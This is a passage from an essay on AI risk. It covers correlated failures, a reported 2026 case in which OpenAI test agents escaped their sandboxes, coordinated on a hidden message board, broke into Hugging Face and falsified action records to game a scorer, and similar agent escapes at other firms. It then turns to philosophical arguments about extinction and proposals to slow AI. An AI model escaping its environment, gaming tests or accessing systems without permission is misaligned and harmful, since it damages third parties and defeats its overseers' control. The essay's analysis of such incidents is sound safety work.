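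Some patients may have been permanently harmed, since a delayed diagnosis can do damage that remains after the computers are restarted. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could examine, and services that directly affected patients failed at more than 200 of them. They did not establish that any patient died as a result, and CrowdStrike disputed their methods.

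CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers delay them. A faulty file then crashes only the first group, which makes trial and error possible again.

### Ten institutions and one model

The CrowdStrike outage was a correlated failure, because millions of machines stopped for the same reason. To see how much a shared cause matters, suppose ten institutions each have a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten rely on one AI model, and only a fault in that model can make them fail, the chance is 5%.

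Most real cases lie in between. The middle row below supposes that one percentage point of each institution's 5% comes from a shared component and that the rest is independent:

| Source of the 5% risk | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate causes | 40% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Partly a shared component | 34% | 1% |
| One shared model | 5% | 5% |

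The average number of institutions that fail is 0.5 in every row, but even a modest shared component accounts for nearly all of the risk that every institution fails. Using ten suppliers therefore offers little protection if all ten build on the same model.

Computer scientists call heavy reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that this reliance can do harm even when the shared system never breaks. In their example of firms choosing among job applicants, a firm using its own judgement may hire a good applicant whom another wrongly rejected, but firms that all use the same algorithm make the same mistake. The firms can then end up with worse employees overall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's own judgement.

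Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and their colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2022. They divide the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate that independent failures would produce. A result of 1 means the failures coincide no more often than they would by chance. For the ten institutions, the result is about 500 billion with the fully shared model.

Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Because these were errors on test questions, they don't show that the models would all turn against people together, but they are a reason not to assume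 that a second company's model would reliably catch the first one's mistakes.

A shared cause can also make repair easier. CrowdStrike's engineers only had to work out why one machine crashed to understand why all 8.5 million did. Monoculture can let a failure reach everywhere at once, but the damage becomes permanent only if something also prevents repair.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

AI agents, which can take many steps towards a goal without human direction, sometimes look for another way in after engineers remove them, unlike faulty files. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments, but many made contact with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models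 and data.

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files posted there. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Those on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests.

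Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some of their tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. According to Greenblatt (2026), within four hours they had found a method that worked for every task. But they wrongly inferred that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got their answers, and most of those who joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI never implemented that check, so the original cheat would have succeeded without the attack.

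Like the crashes in 2024, the failures of the 700 agents were correlated, but for a different reason. Each crashed machine had received the same file directly from CrowdStrike. The agents mostly ran the same experimental model, but they also recruited and instructed one another. A single agent gave about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. Hundreds of agents could therefore act on one agent's discovery within hours.

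OpenAI's technical report gives most of the sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other unauthorised messages, and an OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
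| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after making repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's working systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI links them to Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

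Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes their finding that the actions ran from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, nearly four and a half days. The agents spent the earlier part of that time preparing on other organisations' computers.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and similar credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. One also copied a few rows of private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered the public models and datasets that other developers rely on. Altering them could have spread the harm much further. A lawsuit described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos*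 (2026) alleges that repairing the damage occupied the company's security team for two weeks. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its servers, but it could not undo the exposure of private information.

### Who noticed, and who stopped it

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and used its own AI tools to detect and analyse it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies' investigations turned out to involve the same stolen credentials.

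California sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's own report, it learned from the alert on 19 July, which concerned an attack on OpenAI's systems. On either account, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening.

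The attack slowed before anyone at OpenAI intervened. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the outside investigators could not determine, and activity on the board fell sharply late the next day. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, according to an account on Philipp Dubach's website. But agents remained active inside OpenAI. On 19 July, some agents running a different model regained administrator access to an internal service, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

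OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the model family mainly responsible, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. OpenAI could stop the models because it still controlled the computers they ran on, whereas an AI with its own chips and electricity would have been harder to switch off.

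The outside investigators took no payment and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI had agreed to let them study only the agents' behaviour, so they could not judge how well the safeguards or the response had worked. The account of who missed what therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which had a reputation to protect but also admitted several embarrassing mistakes.

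### Other cases in 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion was the most serious of many such cases. CX Today's *The AI agent security risks CX leaders need to address* reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models reached real systems during security tests. The incidents dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, and Anthropic announced them on 30 July. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes a Meta model that changed another company's internal systems after an outside testing firm accidentally gave it internet access. Google also acknowledged an incident. Two models attempted real hacking during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for danger, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*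 reports that an OpenAI agent doing research broke into a national health database in Australia, a case that came to light in September.

The cases continued into the autumn and extended beyond the big AI companies. In late October, an agent that a security researcher was testing took customer records from WorkOS, a software company. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. WorkOS noticed five days later, when the agent's requests became unusually heavy, and told the public on 2 November. The researcher then came forward and said he had deleted the data. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the company and an independent firm confirmed that his tool was responsible.

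Counts of incidents vary widely because people count different things. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. Many came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour (*OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей*, 2026). In one such set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment or change its settings in 1.5% of runs, and Anthropic rated every case as minor. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 incidents without harming anyone.

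The number of organisations OpenAI notified is a narrower count, but it gives a better idea of what reached the outside world. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after beginning a search through roughly 50 petabytes of records. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* adds that none of the newly found cases was as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and alleges that the public knew about only 27 of these. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI developer had found.

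### Learning while the failures are small

These incidents give some support to the view that AI will become safer through trial and error. None came close to causing a global catastrophe, and the victims recovered. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and promised better-isolated tests and faster intervention. AI companies paused some of their work. In November OpenAI gave four outside groups access to its internal models and systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI also found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The danger was therefore greatest in the tests, where developers had removed protections to see what the models could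 do.

How quickly companies learned is much less encouraging. OpenAI repaired the internal service on 5 and 6 July, and within three days agents had found another way onto the internet. CrowdStrike's engineers had to correct one mistake, whereas OpenAI's were dealing with software that kept searching for others. The models may also have learned from the earlier failures. OpenAI says the agents that set up new message channels on 8 July had been trained while unauthorised messages and internet access were already possible. It does not say that this training caused their behaviour, but a small failure that nobody notices could teach models to cause a larger one.

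In September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent got out of its environment during training. This showed that OpenAI had not yet solved the problem, but not that the reforms had failed, since OpenAI was still putting them in place.

Other companies can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, collected 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and that fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically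 and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Aviation has worked this way for decades, which is one reason a crash in one country makes flying safer in others.

The incidents were also easier to notice than those a careful system might cause. The agents in July posted tens of thousands of messages and overloaded a service their developers were using. At WorkOS, heavy traffic revealed the agent. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They did try to fool the scorer by falsifying records of their own actions, and they left false entries in about 7% of the records the investigators examined, but these were small experiments that anyone reading the records could easily spot.

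A list of known incidents also leaves out undetected ones, so it makes detection look more reliable than it is. OpenAI's search of its old records confirmed this gap by finding activity affecting outside organisations that the company had not reported at the time, but such a search cannot show how much it missed.

The record of 2026 is therefore good evidence that people can find and stop agents that openly break rules on computers their developers control. It is much weaker evidence about the first critical try, when a system might be able to take over and have a reason to avoid detection until then. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new outside evaluators, plans to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect it.

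## How much the size of the loss should count

People could repair most of the damage from the software failures of 2024 and 2026. Many philosophers think that a loss nobody could repair, such as human extinction, would be enormously worse, so even a small chance of it justifies great effort to prevent it. Others agree that extinction would be terrible but dispute how much worse it would be, or deny that the difference should decide what people do now.

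### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best of these and the death of everyone the worst, but he asked whether the difference between the first two is larger than the difference between the last two. He expected most people to say it is, since the first difference accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the second was much larger. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of human history may still be to come. Survivors of the smaller war could eventually continue that history, including its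 art, science and philosophy, but all of it would be lost if everyone died.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his guess about other people on 1,251 British adults. They changed the lesser catastrophe to one that kills 80%, to make recovery more believable, and took out the words "peace" and "nuclear war". Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. Each participant saw one of five versions, and the researchers later repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who thought the step to extinction was the larger one:

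| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity would otherwise enjoy a very long, near-perfect future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the American sample. In a separate group of 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 agreed with Parfit even in the basic version.

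Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the long term. That fits the zebra result, since people presumably feel less for zebras. But the reminder also included a good part of Parfit's own argument, that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe and go on to a long future, and half of the British group still disagreed with him. The study is good evidence that the judgement depends on what people expect the future to hold, but it can't show whose judgement is right.

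### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom put numbers on Parfit's reasoning in his 2013 paper. He assumed that the Earth could support at least a billion people for another billion years. If each of them lives for about a century, the number of future lives is:

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

Bostrom compared actions with uncertain results by their expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8. With 10^16 lives at stake, the project is worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. By this reckoning, it does ten times as much good as a project certain to save ten million people. Bostrom considered the figure of 10^16 conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

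The calculation assumes that if humanity avoids this one danger, it will survive for the whole billion years. That would be strange to expect if other dangers keep arising.

### If the risk never falls

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starting from a model he credits to Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is:

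v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a 20% risk per century, the terms are 0.8v, 0.64v, 0.512v and so on. They add up to 4v, so the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries like this one.

Now suppose that people can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but can't affect later centuries. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival gives them this century, worth v, and a future that again has the value v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore:

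f × r × v/r = fv

If the risk is 20%, survival is worth 5v, and removing all of the risk raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, for a gain of v. If the risk is 1%, survival is worth 100v, but removing the risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the gain is again v. A higher risk means there is more risk to remove but makes survival worth less, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

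In Bostrom's example, this lowers the gain from a hundred million lives to 50. If a billion people live for a century, v is 10^9 lives, and cutting a 20% risk by a millionth of a percentage point gains 10^-8 × 5 × 10^9, or 50 lives.

Thorstad also tried more generous assumptions. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v. If every century is worth v, a project that cut the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five-ninths of v.

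He argues against combining two beliefs that often go together, that extinction is quite likely this century and that reducing the risk is astronomically important. He allows that reducing existential risk may still be quite valuable, since a whole century of human life is a lot to gain. But it would have to compete with fighting poverty or disease, where the benefits are much more certain.

### The time of perils

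The model changes completely if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation enters a "time of perils" when it gains the technology to destroy itself and becomes much safer if it learns to control that technology.

Take a case with a 20% risk in this century and the next, followed by a risk of 0.1% a century for ever. The chance of reaching the safe period is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to 80%. The safe period is worth 999v, so those extra 16 percentage points are worth about 160v. For N dangerous centuries, with a later risk of s, the full formula is:

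gain = v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds v. Everything beyond that comes from the improved chance of reaching safety. With r at 20%, removing all of this century's risk gains the following number of centuries:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
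| 1% | 16 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 28 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 269 | 1 |

The dangerous period must therefore be short and the later period very safe. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, and little risk afterwards, should do almost anything to survive it. If the same odds apply every day for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first weekend, so they might reasonably spend that weekend enjoying themselves.

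Eliminating every human-made danger would still not restore Bostrom's full figure, which assumes that humanity lasts a billion years. Ord estimates the natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 a century. If only that risk remained, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 centuries, or a million years, which is a thousandth of the time Bostrom assumed.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a sharp fall in risk. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how that would make it hundreds of times safer. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but it would do little to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that richer societies spend a growing share of their income on safety because they have more to lose. But in his model the risk comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that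 worry people most, such as engineered diseases and AI, come from new technology, and safety research can itself produce dangerous tools.

Thorstad leaves out the reason that matters most for AI. A superintelligence that reliably served people might help them control the other dangers, and the world might have to survive its arrival only once. The period of danger from AI would then be brief rather than prolonged. But every more powerful generation of systems could create the risk again, and a single authority strong enough to suppress all other dangers would itself be dangerous. The argument from vast stakes therefore needs both an estimate of how likely AI is to go badly and a forecast of the world after it goes well, and there is very little evidence for either.

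### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

The argument about future lives also has trouble at the other extreme, when the numbers are too big. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a reply to a later paper by Thorstad, suggests that the future could hold something like 10^52 happy lives. A one in 10^40 chance of securing them would be worth a trillion lives in expectation. By expected value, that gamble is more than a hundred times better than saving everyone now alive, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call a willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism, and most people find it absurd.

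It is hard to avoid preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a smaller benefit that is certain. Suppose you could save a million people for certain. A 99% chance of saving ten million seems better. Multiplying the chance by 0.99 again to save ten times as many people also seems better. After 2,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to reject one of the trades along the way or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory of uncertain choices faces a dilemma of this kind.

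One response is that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point extra happy people add almost nothing. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, finds serious problems with this idea. How much good an action does today would depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, or on planets we don't know about, because those lives would already have used up part of the limit. The badness of suffering also doesn't seem to have a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. If the value of happiness is limited but the badness of suffering is not, a minuscule chance of a vast hell could outweigh every good future, and extinction would start to look desirable.

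Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. People ordinarily do this, but the cut-off is arbitrary. If a million people could each lower the chance of a disaster by one in a million, and each ignored such a small effect, nobody would act.

The main argument about AI does not depend on settling these questions. Ord estimates the risk at 1 in 10, and Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction ran from 0.03% to 4%. Few people would call it fanatical to take precautions against a 1% chance of dying. Very small probabilities become relevant when one donor or researcher asks how much their own work will change the outcome, or when someone thinks an AI catastrophe is practically impossible but wants to act anyway because so much is at stake. In the second case, the size of the future is a poor reason to act.

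### Counting only people alive now

Some philosophers reject Parfit's view for a different reason. They think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist don't miss anything. On this view, if everybody painlessly became sterile, the only people harmed would be the last generation, who would grow old without children or anyone to look after them.

Ordinary opinion gives this view some support. Schubert and colleagues also asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above neutral. But the same reasoning would permit creating a child who would live in constant agony, since that child doesn't exist yet either, and almost everyone thinks this would be wrong. Defenders can reply that there is a duty to avoid creating misery and no duty to create happiness,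 though they then have to explain the difference. Extinction could also be a great loss even if future lives aren't counted, because it would end every culture and leave unfinished all the projects that people expect others to continue.

Worrying about AI doesn't require settling this, because about eight billion people are alive now. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) reports that median estimates from several expert groups put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 0.4% to 5%. If all of that risk were of extinction, the expected number of deaths would be 32 million to 400 million. The true figures would be lower, because some of the risk is of disempowerment. But even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths.

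Governments could justify a lot of spending on this basis. A $100 billion programme that cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. American agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars for each life saved. The 0.01 figure is the weak point of this estimate, since nobody can yet measure how much a programme would reduce the risk. A person who counts only present people should also count the lives that AI might save, for example by speeding up medical research.

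This argument is robust, but it depends little on permanence. If only present deaths count, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people is four-fifths as bad as extinction, and Parfit's last step, from 99% killed to everyone killed, adds just 1%. The argument also leaves out a permanent loss of human influence in which nobody dies. Anyone who thinks an irreversible disaster is categorically worse than a reversible one has to care about later generations, or about something else that would end with humanity.

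Members of the public seem to use neither calculation consistently. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American put the chance of human extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. They said the chance would have to be 30% and 40%, respectively, for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. A 5% chance implies 400 million expected deaths. Yet when a second group of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

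The researchers then gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which had no effect on their priorities. People may doubt that efforts to prevent extinction would work, or feel a stronger duty to those who are suffering now. The answers also depend heavily on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that it should be the very highest priority.

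### Large effects as evidence of danger

All these calculations take the probability of a catastrophe as given and multiply it by the size of the loss. A different argument uses the size of AI's effects on society to estimate that probability. In the version that Grace and Young collected, AI will have very large effects on society, and large effects generally raise the chance of large risks.

One objection to giving weight to the size of the loss is that the world's electricity supply also has enormous effects, compared with having none, but nobody regards power companies as an existential risk. Another is that small actions can have huge consequences through long chains of accidents, so the same reasoning might tell people never to leave the house.

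A technology has to reach everyone before it can harm everyone, and AI plausibly will reach everyone. That removes one reason for ignoring the danger, but it does very little to show that harm is likely. Smallpox vaccination changed the lives of people everywhere and ended a disease that had killed hundreds of millions, and it was overwhelmingly good. The case for a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on explaining what would go wrong, such as an AI learning the wrong goal or people losing the power to bargain with their governments.

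An earlier version, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), is more modest and easier to defend. On this version, advanced AI will probably change humanity's long-term course more than other developments will, and people seem able to influence the outcome, so trying to do so is especially likely to be worthwhile. This could be true even if disaster were very unlikely. The weakest premise is that people can influence the outcome. As the researcher Ben Garfinkel has pointed out, the industrial revolution transformed the world, but people living at the time may have had no feasible way to improve its long-term effects.

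AI Impacts adds that scale is more useful for dismissing trivial questions, such as which jam to buy, than for choosing between two important causes. How large something seems also depends on how people group things. AI looks enormous when treated as a single development, but so does "modern science", and one improvement to an algorithm looks small.

The particle colliders show why size and probability need separate evidence. A stable strangelet could have destroyed the Earth, which was a good reason to check the physics carefully but not to think that strangelets were likely. Someone who raises their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe because it would be so terrible, and then multiplies that estimate by the number of lives at stake, counts the size of the loss twice.

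### Permanent losses that are not catastrophes

Bostrom concluded from his calculation that people who want to do the most good, without favouring anyone, should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this rule, even for people who accept that the far future matters most.

Its main example is a world in which small terrorist groups can make diseases that would kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also be somewhat authoritarian and would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and a certain 95 with it. Under Bostrom's rule, the world should choose the government because it prevents an existential catastrophe, but taking the risk has the higher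 expected value.

The paper separates the two effects with a formula:

change in value = (P1 − P0) × K0 + P1 × (K1 − K0)

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript 0 means doing nothing, and 1 means acting. In the example, the first part, (P₁ − P₀) × K₀, is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the second, P₁ × (K₁ − K₀), is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a total of −4. Bostrom's rule counts only the first part.

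Ignoring the second part would do little harm if futures came in two kinds, excellent and nearly worthless. Bostrom has suggested that they might, because any good enough civilisation would gradually approach the best possible one. Forethought's paper gives reasons to doubt this. A permanent dictator could learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide up the resources of space. If the groups that used them well controlled 30%, the future would have roughly 30% of its possible value, which is neither excellent nor nearly worthless.

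Another defence of the rule is that only extinction is permanent, since dictatorships and ideologies all fade eventually. The paper argues that AI could change this. A system assigned to enforce a constitution could keep exact copies of itself and check that its goals had not drifted, for as long as it had power and hardware. The defence also faces Torres's Problem of Bad Extinction, because a misaligned AI that killed everyone and carried on by itself would count as a surviving civilisation.

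The paper concludes that people should pay attention to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, including decisions about who controls advanced AI, what rights digital minds have and how countries divide up space. The general point is sound, although the figure is arbitrary and nobody can measure such small changes in the value of the whole future. An AI that left people comfortable but permanently took away some of their influence might not cause an existential catastrophe on anyone's definition, and the loss could still be very large.

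The world government example also depends on the harm being permanent. If people reformed the government after a tenth of the future's value had passed, the average loss would be 0.5 instead of 5, and accepting the government to remove a 1% chance of extinction would be the better choice.

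## Proposals to slow AI because its harm could be permanent

Permanence can justify caution even for someone who gives no weight to future generations, because people can't revise an irreversible choice when they learn more. Economists developed this argument in the 1970s for decisions about dams and wilderness. Since 2023, campaigners, AI researchers and eventually the heads of the leading AI companies have proposed ways to slow AI, and some describe what they want as an "option".

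### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could either preserve or develop. If people leave a wild valley alone this year, they can still flood it for a dam next year, but once they flood it they can't restore it. Preserving the valley therefore has extra value if they might learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth. Economists call this quasi-option value, or more loosely option value, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, and it appears in an ordinary calculation of expected value.

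Suppose a company could release an AI system in either of two periods. A safe system brings a benefit of 100 in each period of use. There is a 1% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case releasing it brings no benefit and causes a permanent loss of 20,000. If the company waits one period, it will find out whether the system is safe.

release now = 0.99 × 200 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −2

wait and learn = 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99

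Never releasing the system is worth 0. Someone who overlooked the chance to learn would compare that with −2 for releasing it immediately, and would narrowly decide never to release it. Waiting is worth 99 because the company still gets half the benefit if the system is safe and doesn't release it if it is dangerous.

The answer changes if the harm can be repaired, or if the company learns nothing by waiting:

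| Assumption | Release now | Wait one period, then decide or release |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent, and waiting reveals it | −2 | 99 |
| The company can stop the harm at a loss of 100 | 197 | 99 |
| The harm is permanent, and waiting reveals nothing | −2 | −101 |

In the last row, the company loses a period of benefits and then takes the same risk anyway. It would do better never to release the system.

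Waiting isn't always better just because the harm could be permanent. In this example, if the chance of danger were below about 0.5%, releasing the system at once would be worth more than waiting. Imperfect tests also reduce the value of delay. If the company's test caught 90% of dangerous systems and raised no false alarms, waiting would be worth 79. If it caught only half, waiting and then releasing whatever passed would be worth −1. A larger possible loss would require a more reliable test. If the loss were 2 million instead of 20,000, releasing systems that passed would make sense only if the test caught more than 99.5% of dangerous ones.

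The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That is reasonable for a valley, which ecologists can study while it stays wild, but people may learn some facts about AI only by building and using it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) makes this case for releasing weaker systems first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. In the example, suppose a small trial would show whether the system was safe, with a benefit of 1 if it was and a loss of 1 if it was not. Running the trial would be worth about 100, slightly more than waiting. The trial is useful only if a dangerous system would misbehave during it, and MIRI doubts that a system able to deceive its testers would do so.

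### Sunstein's two principles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned option value into a rule for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should pay for the option to prevent it later. His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses.

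The two principles support different measures. The permanence of a disaster gives regulators a reason to delay AI development while they learn more, whereas its size gives them a reason to take precautions of any kind, including ones that cause no delay, such as better security at AI companies.

Neither principle determines how much to give up to keep options open. Sunstein himself observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Regulators who tried to keep every option open would never approve anything.

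### From an extinction warning to a plan for pacing

Four public appeals show how the requests have changed:

| Appeal | Request | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Reach and permanence |
| Call for a prohibition, October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Extinction, and loss of freedom and control |
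| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Tools for slowing all the leading developers together | Speed of progress, and competition |
| Dario Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Outside evaluators, then shared limits, then international agreement | Loss of control, and damage that spreads widely |

The 2023 statement, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relies most heavily on reach and permanence, since extinction involves both. It is also the least specific, comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war without asking anyone to stop or slow down. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman and Amodei did not sign that letter, according to The Indian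 Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised the 2025 call for a prohibition with no fixed end date. The concerns listed in the call range from people becoming economically obsolete to extinction, so they also include a permanent loss of influence in which nobody dies.

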